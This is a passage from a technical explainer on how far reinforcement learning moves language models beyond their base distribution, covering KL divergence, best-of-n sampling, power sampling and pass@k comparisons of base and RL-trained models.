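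The S² does not count the draws needed to get a passing answer. The analysis trains only on answers that pass, so the model keeps drawing until it gets one. If a wrong choice let the answer pass only half the time, b's ratio would be 2, which is better for learning, but the starting policy would pass only about once in 860,000 attempts. The number of iterations stays moderate, but the number of draws needed for the first iterations grows exponentially with the length of the answer. The iteration count also grows with the inverse square of the probability that the base model picks the right skill at its weakest step, so a skill the model rarely uses slows training even if its advantage is large.

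Through transfer, a model can also learn the wrong thing. In one of Barzilai and colleagues' examples, the prompt is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two digits, each 1 or 2. The answer "1, 1" always passes, while "2, 2" passes only if the prompt was 1. The model's choice can differ between the two positions but not between the prompts. Let p be the probability that it writes 1 at each position. If the first digit is 1, the answer passes when the second is also 1, which has probability p. If the first digit is 2, the answer passes when the second is also 2 and the prompt was 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. So 1 is the better first digit only if p is above one third.

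If the base model starts at p = 0.3, RL lowers p and the model ends up always writing "2, 2", which passes half the time. The base model writes "1, 1" on 9% of its attempts, so best-of-n with the same checker would typically find it within a dozen draws. RL moves away from this easily sampled answer because the two prompts share their logits, and the updates from the successes of "2, 2" on one prompt outweigh the updates from the other.

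### When training gets no signal

In the all-or-nothing version of the 20-token task, the batch contains no successes, and even the exact gradient is tiny. Developers often blame the lack of successes, which is a failure of exploration. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the tiny gradient is a separate obstacle.

Their theorem bounds the gradient for a single prompt by the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers to it:

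size of the gradient ≤ 6 × L × J × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

L is the number of tokens in the answer, and J measures how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. If nearly all of a model's answers to a prompt score the same, even if they all score badly, the standard deviation of the scores is close to zero and so is the gradient. In the 20-token example, J is 1 and the standard deviation is 10^-20, so the bound is about 6 × 10^-12, far larger than the true gradient of 2 × 10^-39.

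Razin and colleagues separated this effect from poor exploration by building classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not one of those several. Even with exact gradients, RL failed to learn those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training on the correct labels learned them quickly. The result held for small networks on handwritten digits, photographs and sentence pairs.

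The difference comes from the logarithm in the supervised objective. RL maximises the probability p of the right label, so the gradient on that label's logit is p × (1 − p). Supervised training maximises log p, so its gradient is 1 − p, which is largest when the model is most wrong. On the all-b string, the supervised gradient would be 19.8. In a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues prove that the time RL needs grows at least as fast as one over the square of the reward's standard deviation, while the time supervised training needs grows only with the logarithm of one over the standard deviation. For a success probability of e^-30, these come to about 10^13 and 15, up to constant factors.

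The same problem appeared in language tasks with the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of seven datasets, many prompts had a low average reward with almost no variation. One of the three was NarrativeQA, where the model has to answer questions about a passage. The untrained model often just continued the passage instead. RL alone reached an average training reward of 0.10 on NarrativeQA, and a higher learning rate, a higher temperature or a bonus for varied output didn't improve on it. Adding a phase of supervised training before RL raised the reward to 0.54. With only 40% of the usual supervised steps and 1% of the examples, RL still reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full phase.

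That remedy is common, but it doesn't extend what RL itself can reach. The correct answers came from people, and supervised training made them probable enough to be sampled and reinforced during RL.

Variation in the reward is necessary for learning but not sufficient. In Barzilai and colleagues' hardest case, parity, the model reads d bits and has to report whether an odd number of the bits in a hidden set of positions have a particular value. At each position, the model either includes the bit or skips it. If it makes even one wrong choice, its answer is right half the time by chance, and further mistakes don't lower that figure. The reward varies as much as a pass/fail reward can, but RL can learn almost nothing from it, because a correct choice at one position helps only if all the others are correct too. The advantage of a correct choice is 1/2^(d−1), or about two in a million for 20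 bits. Barzilai and colleagues think such tasks are unusual for language models, because wrong steps in ordinary reasoning tend to lower the chance of a correct result.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the general case, the number of reward checks needed can be exponential in the answer's length, N. They call a prompt "on the support" of the base model if the probability of its correct answer, α, is not exponentially small in N. A prompt can therefore be off the support even if its correct answer has a nonzero probability. On the support, the number of checks grows in proportion to 1/α, and policy-gradient methods come close to the best rate that any method can achieve. Off the support, the number can be exponential. To describe a base model across many prompts, they use its likelihood quantile. The 5% quantile, for example, is the probability of the correct answer that separates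 the hardest 5% of prompts from the rest. Getting the error rate below 5% with outcome rewards takes a number of checks proportional to one over that quantile.

More pre-training helps only up to a point. In the worst case, if any pre-training method has too few labelled examples to reach a given error rate, the model does no better than random guessing on at least that share of prompts. With somewhat more examples, ordinary supervised training reaches that error rate by itself, and RL can add little. This limit is called the base model barrier.

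These lower bounds show only that some tasks and features are this hard. They also assume one correct answer per prompt, whereas a mathematics question may have a vast number of correct solutions. When features overlap, as in the curriculum example, training on prompts that the model can already solve may help it learn to solve ones that it can't. Still, the bounds rule out a guarantee that RL with outcome rewards will teach the model to solve those harder prompts.

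Their algorithm also avoids exact zeros in a simple way. It draws half its exploratory samples from the base model and half uniformly at random from all possible answers. Every answer then has a probability of at least k^-N/2 of being drawn, even if the base model gives it zero. RL of this kind can therefore reach any sequence, but it finds those with zero probability under the base model only by random guessing, which is very unlikely to produce a particular long sequence.

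### Fixed samples and fresh ones

In all the examples where RL succeeded, it drew new rollouts from the changed policy. To save compute, developers sometimes sample only once, from the base model, then score the results and train on them as if they were supervised data. Shu and colleagues work out how to make this match RL with a KL penalty. If each stored answer is weighted by exp(r/β)/Z, the target of supervised training on an unlimited number of them is exactly the optimum π*.

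A finite dataset S of stored answers omits part of that target. Shu and colleagues prove that if a policy gives all its probability to answers in S, its score on reward minus penalty falls short of the optimum by at least β × log(1/π*(S)). In the earlier example, the correct answers have probability e^-30 and β = 0.01. The optimum gives a probability of about e^-70 to everything except the correct answers, so a policy limited to a dataset without any of them falls short by at least 0.01 × 70 = 0.7. This is the reward of 1 for a correct answer minus the penalty of 0.3 for moving 30 nats. Further passes over the same data can't close the gap. To have a good chance of storing even one correct answer, the developer needs a number of samples proportional to the inverse of the correct answers' probability.

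The theorem compares policies that are confined to the stored answers, but a trained network isn't confined to them. In the 20-token example with the fraction reward, suppose a developer draws 1,000 strings from the base model and sets β so low that only the string with the highest reward counts. That string typically has two or three b's. If it has three, fitting the shared logit to it gives b a probability of 3/20, or 0.15. The probability of the all-b string then rises from 10^-40 to about 3 × 10^-17, although the dataset contains nothing close to it. The stored data still limit how far one round of training can move the network.

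Drawing a fresh set from the new policy removes that limit. Shu and colleagues show that repeating the procedure, with the current policy as the next reference, amounts to a known RL method, policy mirror descent. With 1,000 new strings in each round, a typical run of the example would be:

| Round | Probability of b while sampling | Most b's in one string | Probability of the all-b string |
|---|---|---|---|
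| 1 | 0.01 | 3 | 10^-40 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 9 | 3 × 10^-17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 16 | 10^-7 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.01 |

The fourth round brings the total to 4,000 samples and contains about a dozen copies of the all-b string. Best-of-n with 4,000 samples from the base model would return a string with three b's, or perhaps four. With the all-or-nothing reward, all 1,000 strings in the first round would get the same weight, so the model fitted to them, which starts the second round, would match the base model apart from sampling noise.

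## How many samples a given improbability costs

Best-of-n would need about 10^40 draws to find the string of 20 b's, which four rounds of sampling and retraining found with 4,000. Training reduces the number of draws very little for questions that a base model already gets right every few attempts. Real tasks fall between these extremes, and the reduction depends mostly on p, the probability that one draw from the base model succeeds.

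The average wait for a first success is 1/p draws. Stopping after exactly 1/p draws is risky, since the chance of a hit, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is then only about 63%. A 95% chance takes about three times as many draws:

| Chance that one draw succeeds | In nats | Average wait | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 299 |
| 10^-4 | 9.2 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
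| 10^-8 | 18.4 | 10^8 | 3 × 10^8 |
| e^-30 | 30 | 10^13 | 3 × 10^13 |

The last row is Chan's figure. If each answer has 1,000 tokens, a data centre that generates a million tokens per second would take about 340 years to produce the average number of samples needed. Ten times as much hardware would reach answers only 2.3 nats less probable in the same time.

### What a run of failures rules out

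If a base model fails a question n times in a row, the largest success probability per sample, p, compatible with this at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. Wu and colleagues calculate a value of 3.7 × 10^-4 for 8,192 samples, one of the largest budgets in their experiments. So 8,192 failures show only that success is at least 7.9 nats improbable. Establishing an improbability of 30 nats this way would take 3 × 10^13 failures.

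Rare successes also make comparisons between models noisy. If p is 10^-4, a run of 8,192 draws has a 56% chance of containing at least one success. Two runs of the same model would therefore differ about half the time, with a success in one and none in the other. Someone who thought the runs came from different models would wrongly conclude that an ability had been gained or lost. Checker errors can look like successes too. If the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, there is the same 56% chance that it will accept at least one of 8,192 bad answers.

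*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained by RL to follow prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. The RL version solved 20 prompts that the base model had missed in 128 tries. But 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%, and with 1,024 tries the base model solved half of the 20.

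For one known answer, no sampling is necessary. A developer can feed the text to the base model and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The total probability of all correct answers is harder to get, because nobody can list them. If an RL-trained policy finds correct answers often, its rollouts offer a way in:

p = the average, over rollouts y from π, of q(y)/π(y) if y is correct, and 0 if it isn't

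This is the inverse of the importance ratio. In the 20-position example, the policy trained on the fraction reward writes the all-b string 82% of the time. If only that string counts as correct, a few dozen of its rollouts are enough to recover the figure of 10^-40. With long answers, the ratios can differ by hundreds of nats. A handful of rollouts then dominates the average, and the estimate is usually too low because the rollouts miss correct answers that the policy rarely writes.

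### Which 30 nats?

Chan said that RL finds sentences with a cross-entropy of 30 or more nats with respect to the base distribution. Cross-entropy is the average of −log q(y) over the policy's answers. Taken literally, it is a poor measure of how far RL has moved the policy, because long answers are improbable even without RL. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Wu and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.42 nats per token for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A 1,000-token answer sampled from a distribution with that entropy has a −log probability of about 420 nats, and an answer of the same length at only 30 nats would be unusually predictable.

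RL can even lead a model to produce answers that are more probable under the base model than the base model's own answers. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) took answers to MATH500 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from a version trained with GRPO, and computed the average log-probability per token of each answer under the base model. The GRPO answers were concentrated at the highest values. The KL divergence from the base model is still positive, because it equals the cross-entropy minus the policy's entropy, and RL can reduce the entropy by more than the cross-entropy. For example, if the base model's answers have an average negative log-probability of 420 nats, a policy with a cross-entropy of 300 nats and an entropy of 250 has a KL divergence of 50 nats.

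The 30 nats are better read as a log ratio, log π(y) − log q(y). Best-of-n can return y only if y is among the n draws from q, which has probability at most n × q(y), so it can't raise any text's probability by more than a factor of n. If RL has made a text e^30 times as probable, best-of-n needs at least e^30 draws to make that text equally probable.

Developers rarely need the same text, though, so what matters is the total probability c of all correct answers under the base model. For a policy that always answers correctly, Wu and colleagues split the divergence into two parts:

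KL(π, q) = −log c + KL(π, q restricted to correct answers)

The first part of the divergence is what correctness requires, and the second comes from preferring some correct answers to others. Suppose the base model gets a question right 30% of the time, and the policy always gives one particular correct solution, to which the base model assigns probability e^-420. The divergence is 420 nats, of which correctness accounts for 1.2. Best-of-n would find a correct answer in about three draws.

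The second part is never negative, so c is at least e^−KL. If a policy always succeeds at a divergence of 10 nats, the base model needs an average of at most e^10, or about 22,000, samples to succeed once. A small divergence therefore guarantees that sampling is feasible, but sampling may also be feasible when the divergence is large. Chan's comparison with 10^13 samples holds if the 30 nats are −log c. RL policies that produce texts with a log ratio of 30 nats are much weaker evidence for the comparison, since some or nearly all of those nats may come from changes in style or length, or from favouring one method.

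### The divergence of best-of-n

The formula for best-of-n's own divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, comes from a short calculation. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the share of the base model's probability that lies on answers scoring no higher than a given one. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws it has density n × u^(n−1), and the divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

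log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

since log u averages −1/n under this density. Best-of-e^30 has a divergence of 29 nats.

The calculation treats u as continuous, so no two draws ever have the same value. Papers on RLHF long quoted the result as an equality for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If all answers have different scores and none has a base probability above δ, the true value is below the bound by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This gap is usually negligible for long free-form answers. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10^-12, it is at most two millionths of a nat.

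The divergence falls far below the formula's value when repeats or ties are common. In Beirami and colleagues' example, a model has two equally probable answers, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better one almost every time, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. A pass/fail check also limits the divergence for long answers. If 30% of the base model's answers pass and the developer returns any passing one, the divergence never exceeds 1.2 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000.

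In the 20-position example with the fraction reward, best-of-1,000 typically returns a string with two or three b's. Because many strings tie on reward, its divergence from the base model is about 5.2 nats, slightly below the formula's 5.9. The trained policy, which writes b with probability 0.99 at each position, is 90 nats from the base model. The formula gives 90 nats when n is about 3 × 10^39.

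Beirami and colleagues also show that the best-of-n answer can beat a single draw from the base model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit is already 99.9% for 1,000 samples, so going to Chan's 10^13 raises it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Win rates are therefore nearly useless for detecting rare successes.

### How far RL runs move

Gao and colleagues found that RL produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n in their experiments, and concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Changes unrelated to the reward can increase the divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. When they added a KL penalty, the divergence levelled off during training, and answer quality was affected much as it was by stopping early.

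Without a penalty, the divergence grew quadratically, as it does when steps keep pointing the same way, because KL behaves like a squared distance for small changes. A hundred steps of 0.001 nats each, all in one direction, produce a divergence of about 10 nats, not the 0.1 nats you would get by adding them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that training a model on its own samples keeps each RL update small in KL even without a penalty, but a long run can still move the model far from where it started.

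According to Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the first RLHF work on language models chose a target for the total divergence and adjusted the penalty strength β by at most 2% after each step to stay near it. A fixed β also limits the divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any policy that beats the base model on reward minus penalty has an average divergence of at most 1/β. For β = 0.05, the value Lambert gives for the open-source library open-instruct, the limit would be 20 nats, which best-of-n matches at about a billion samples. But this assumes that the penalty adds up the log ratios of all the tokens in an answer. If the software averages them instead, the limit for a 1,000-token answer is 20,000 nats, which is too high to matter in practice.

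Many recent recipes have no penalty. Lambert's examples include the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. In TMax, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version set β to zero. Lambert also shows a run of about a million rollouts without a penalty on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2. The reward climbed throughout, while the divergence rose at first and then fluctuated. Removing the penalty therefore doesn't always produce the accelerating growth in divergence that Gao and colleagues saw.

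RL also appears to stay closer to the base model than supervised training does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty for RL. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models had a smaller KL divergence from the base model than the supervised ones. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found smaller divergences for GRPO than for supervised fine-tuning.

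Both works measured the divergence in the opposite direction, as an average over the base model's answers. This suits their subject, how much a model forgets, but it barely registers new behaviour. Suppose a policy acts like the base model half the time and otherwise writes a text that the base model would produce with probability e^-1000. The divergence is 0.7 nats when averaged over the base model's answers and about 499 nats when averaged over the policy's. A small average over the base model's answers therefore shows that RL has kept most of what the base model did, but it is little evidence of whether RL has also reached something rare.

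A small divergence per token can also add up to a large one over a whole answer. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a divergence that rose from 0.02 to 0.08 nats per token and describes the drift as mild. At 0.08 nats per token, a 500-token answer accumulates 40 nats, and matching that with best-of-n would take more than 10^17 samples. The paper used DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers and is not RL in the sense used here, but the arithmetic is the same.

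The total is probably spread unevenly over the answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared base models with their RL-trained versions token by token and found substantial changes at only a small share of positions. This held even for DAPO, a GRPO variant trained without a KL penalty, although its changes were more widespread than those of the other method tested.

### Counting samples instead of nats

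Divergence overstates how many samples a developer needs, so it makes sense to measure the number directly. Bhatnagar defines an exchange rate, the smallest n at which best-of-n from the base model is as accurate as one sample from the RL-trained model. On 398 new prompts for the image model, the rate was 7.5 when the picker always recognised a correct image. That corresponds to about 2 nats, far fewer than 30.

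The average combines two kinds of prompt with different results. For the four fifths of prompts that did not specify a position, a person who looked through up to three images from the base model found a correct one about as often as a single image from the RL model was correct. For prompts that did, such as one object to the left of another, a person found a correct image among eight from the base model only 52% of the time, while a single image from the RL model was correct 92% of the time.

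A real picker makes mistakes, and drawing more samples doesn't remove them. With a vision-language model choosing the image, best-of-16 was 9.3 percentage points behind one RL image in the study's main test, and best-of-32 had still not caught up. The gap was smaller, about 6 points, when people judged the images. Best-of-16 also uses about 16 times as much compute per prompt, so Bhatnagar estimates that RL saves enough to offset 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. A developer may therefore prefer RL even for answers that sampling could easily find.

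The value of 7.5 doesn't apply to text, because image models work differently from language models and this RL run used one narrow family of prompts. The method can still be used for text, and it avoids the ambiguity in Chan's figure because it counts any correct output as a success.

### Checking before the answer is finished

The figure of 10^13 samples is also based on the developer scoring only complete answers. If a scorer can judge unfinished ones, the developer needs far fewer samples. Blockwise best-of-n draws several versions of the next stretch of text, keeps the best and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues note that it generally offers similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with a tenth as many samples.

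The reduction in samples can be far larger. In the 20-position example, a sampler that sees the fraction reward after every token can redraw each token until it gets a b. This takes about 100 draws per position, or 2,000 tokens in total, the same number as in 100 complete strings. It produces the all-b string, which has an improbability of 92 nats, without changing the weights. Best-of-n on complete strings has to get all 20 positions right in the same draw, so their improbabilities multiply. With the all-or-nothing reward, partial strings give no signal, so stepwise sampling is no better than best-of-n, and RL fails for the same reason. Much of RL's advantage in this example therefore comes from partial credit, which a sampler can also use.

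### Power sampling

Karan and Du tried to match RL with no reward at all. If RL mostly concentrates a model on answers it already finds probable, they reasoned, one should be able to write down such a concentrated distribution and sample from it. Their choice was the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales:

p_α(y) = q(y)^α / (the sum of q(y′)^α over all answers y′)

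With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature to 1/4 gives a different result, because it raises each token's probability to the fourth power separately instead of raising the probability of the whole text. In a toy problem from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), the model starts either by planning, with probability 0.4, or by guessing, with probability 0.6. Suppose planning always leads to the same answer and guessing leads to either of two answers equally often, so the three complete answers have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. At a temperature of 1/4, the weights at the first token are 0.4^4 for planning and 0.6^4 for guessing, so the model plans 16% of the time. Under the power distribution, the weights are 0.4^4 and 0.3^4 + 0.3^4, so it plans 61% of the time. The power distribution favours first steps that lead to a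 few probable answers over first steps that lead to many improbable ones.

Nobody can compute the sum over all answers, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two answers' probabilities. The sampler writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position and rewrites everything from there to the end of the block. It then keeps or rejects the new version at random, with a bias towards more probable text. After ten attempts at rewriting, it moves on to the next block. If the rewriting used the plain base model and α were 4, a new ending half as probable as the old one would have a one-in-eight chance of being kept. In their experiments, Karan and Du instead used the base model at a temperature of 1/4 for the rewriting and adjusted the acceptance rule to match.

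The table shows single-answer accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the programming test HumanEval and the science test GPQA. The GRPO version had trained on mathematics problems like those in MATH500.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

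On MATH500, power sampling closed most of the gap between the base model and the RL-trained one, without training or a checker. But low temperature alone provided 19 of the 25 points gained, so comparing against the base model at temperature 1 overstates the benefit of both RL and power sampling. With a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling scored 50.8% on the same benchmark and GRPO scored 40.6%. This lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because GRPO had barely improved on the base model's 40.0%.

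The results favoured power sampling more clearly when the models made several attempts at each question. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1. At large k, it matched the base model, while GRPO levelled off lower.

Sampling from the power distribution takes about nine times as many generated tokens per answer as ordinary sampling. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this increase to starting each rewrite at a random position. The power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain, so most rewrites start where the model is already fairly certain. The paper's sampler concentrates its rewrites on the uncertain points.

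Power sampling's factor of nine is very small next to 10^13, but it doesn't achieve the same result. Power sampling shifts probability from rare answers to probable ones. At α = 4, an answer 30 nats less probable than its main alternative becomes 120 nats less probable, and the all-b string falls from 10^-40 to about 10^-160. The results on MATH500 suggest that much of what GRPO added there was within a few nats of the base model's usual behaviour. Power sampling offers no way to reach a correct answer that is unlikely under the base model, which requires a reward or a great many draws.

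## What experiments found about answers the base model almost never gives

On MATH500, GRPO training made a model much more likely to answer correctly in a single attempt, but with many attempts per question, its success rate levelled off below the base model's. Since 2025, researchers have used such comparisons to ask whether RL adds new answers or only makes existing ones more frequent. They usually plot pass@k against k for the base model and its RL-trained version.

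A base model might solve every question in a test on 1% of its attempts, while an RL-trained version always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. With one attempt per question, they score 1% and 50%. With 1,000 attempts, the base model scores nearly 100% and the RL-trained version still scores 50%. If RL kept every question the base model can solve and added some that it almost never solves, the RL-trained version would score higher at any practical number of attempts. A real training run can gain some questions and lose others, and a curve of score against number of attempts shows only the net change.

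Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k of the n, picked at random, would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Two correct answers in 100 give a pass@10 of about 19%.

### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, plotted these curves for mathematics, programming and questions about images. Their mathematics models included Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and k went up to 128 or 1,024 depending on the test. The RL-trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative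 problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL-trained counterpart at k = 128.

They also followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 competition problems for training and 821 similar ones held back:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
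| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The gains at one attempt are far larger than the losses at 256, and the losses built up gradually. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on these problems, all six scored within about two points of the base model at k = 256, and slightly above it on MATH500.

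Lists of the problems each model solved show whether RL training added new ones, which average scores don't. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one range of problems from a programming test, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

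Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model could have written the RL-trained model's answers. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and found that these answers had perplexities similar to those of the base model's more probable answers. Karan and Du found similar results on MATH500. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model's distribution already contained all the reasoning paths that RL used, but 16 answers per model on each of two problems is little evidence for such a broad conclusion. A per-token average can also hide an improbable step. In a 1,000-token answer with an average surprisal of 0.4 nats, a single token at 30 nats raises the perplexity only from 1.49 to 1.54.

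The method can detect new ability. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed well above its base model at every k. This kind of training is called distillation, and the correct answers come from outside the model being trained.

### Lucky guesses and missing tokens

When k is large, a model can get the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking at random would give a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model had one for four of the six. On easier school mathematics, the base model had one for 24 of 25 problems and the RL-trained model for 23. Guessing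 can't explain the programming results either, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

What counts as valid is partly a matter of judgement. In one base-model solution from Yue and colleagues, the first attempt ends with a negative number of residents and the second with the equation 900 = 1924. The third reaches the right answer, 73, but justifies it loosely.

The decoding settings have the opposite effect and hide answers. Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. Suppose two tokens share nearly all the probability at some step. The low temperature widens the gap between them, and top-p removes the weaker token if the stronger one then has at least 95%, which happens when the weaker token's original probability is below about 15%. If every correct solution needs a token that plain sampling would draw one time in eight, the model may score zero on the question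 however many answers are sampled.

These zeros also affect RL-trained models, and more severely when training has sharpened their predictions. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128. Sampling 32 rollouts per question during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly.

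### ProRL and a count of gains and losses

Liu, Diao and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), after training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for unusually long with GRPO, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. They argued that curves cross mainly in areas such as mathematics, where the base model is already well trained, and that RL can add much more elsewhere. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the *ProRL* evidence came from puzzles that the base model did poorly on, taken from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked tasks.

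In the current version of *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues tested the ProRL models with much larger budgets, up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and 2,048 for most other questions. They counted a question as gained if only the RL-trained model solved it, and as lost if only the base model did. The second ProRL model and its base both solved 2,388 of 3,404 questions, and neither solved 793. ProRL lost 175 questions and gained 48. Only 9 of the gained questions were in mathematics.

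| RL-trained model | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B (256 attempts, mathematics only) | 83 | 104 |

Two runs of an unchanged model would gain and lose coverage about equally often, so ProRL's loss is real. The differences for Phi-4 and OLMo-2 are small enough to be due to chance.

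The ratio of 175 lost questions to 48 gained makes RL look worse at finding new answers than it was, because the base model had solved about three times as many questions as it had failed. ProRL lost 6.8% of the 2,563 questions that the base model had solved and gained 5.7% of the 841 that the base model had failed. Some of the 841 may also be beyond any model of this size.

A second check depends less on sampling luck. Wu and colleagues computed the probability that the base model and ProRL each assign to solutions written by two stronger models. On AIME 2024 questions that ProRL no longer solved, the average surprisal of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions rose from 0.53 nats per token under the base model to 0.75 under ProRL. On olympiad questions that ProRL newly solved, it fell from 0.50 to 0.32. Each comparison rests on a handful of questions, but both results are consistent with the counts.

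The Reasoning Gym tasks show how much the verdict depends on k:

| Task | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest k | Base, largest k | ProRL, largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| arc_1d | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
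| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

On the dice task, the base model solved none of the questions with four attempts per question, 48% with 1,024 and all of them with 8,192. A researcher who stopped at four would have wrongly concluded that the base model lacked the ability. Some of the later successes could be lucky guesses, because the answer is a single fraction and the checker doesn't evaluate the reasoning.

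ProRL stayed ahead of the base model even at the largest number of attempts tested on three tasks: graph colouring with 20 vertices, arc_1d (transforming rows of digits) and boxnet (writing a structured list of key–value pairs). Its lead on graph colouring looks temporary, because the base model's score rose from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 90% at 4,096. The lead on boxnet seems more likely to last, since it grew from 7 points at one attempt to 15 at 16,384, but the base model still solved a third of the boxnet questions.

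Part of ProRL's original advantage probably came from formatting. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym data and usually wrote answers in the format the checker expected, while the base model wrote fractions in a different notation or wrapped its lists in extra symbols. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the checker accept such variants, so their scores are not directly comparable with the original ones. They suggest that the remaining gains may have come from RL making the model better at combining steps it could already do some of the time, or from the model still being better at following the format. They did not test which explanation was correct.

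On leg counting, ProRL scored 30% with both two attempts and 1,024, so more sampling did not help. A hypothetical model that always solves some questions and never solves the others would show the same pattern. Yet ProRL's choice of individual tokens had become slightly more varied. On five mathematics tests, its average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats. Its final answers became less varied, with their entropy falling from 1.30 to 0.66.

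Other training on the same questions does not always have this effect. Wu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by supervised fine-tuning and another with the RL method DAPO, using the same dataset, and gave each version 256 attempts per question. On the olympiad problems, the supervised version gained 49 questions and lost 25, while the DAPO version gained 25 and lost 61. On Minerva, the DAPO version scored higher than the supervised one with one attempt (41% against 36%) but lower with 256 (55% against 67%). The comparison favors supervised training, because the worked solutions supply information that RL has to find by sampling.

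### Where the changes sit in an answer

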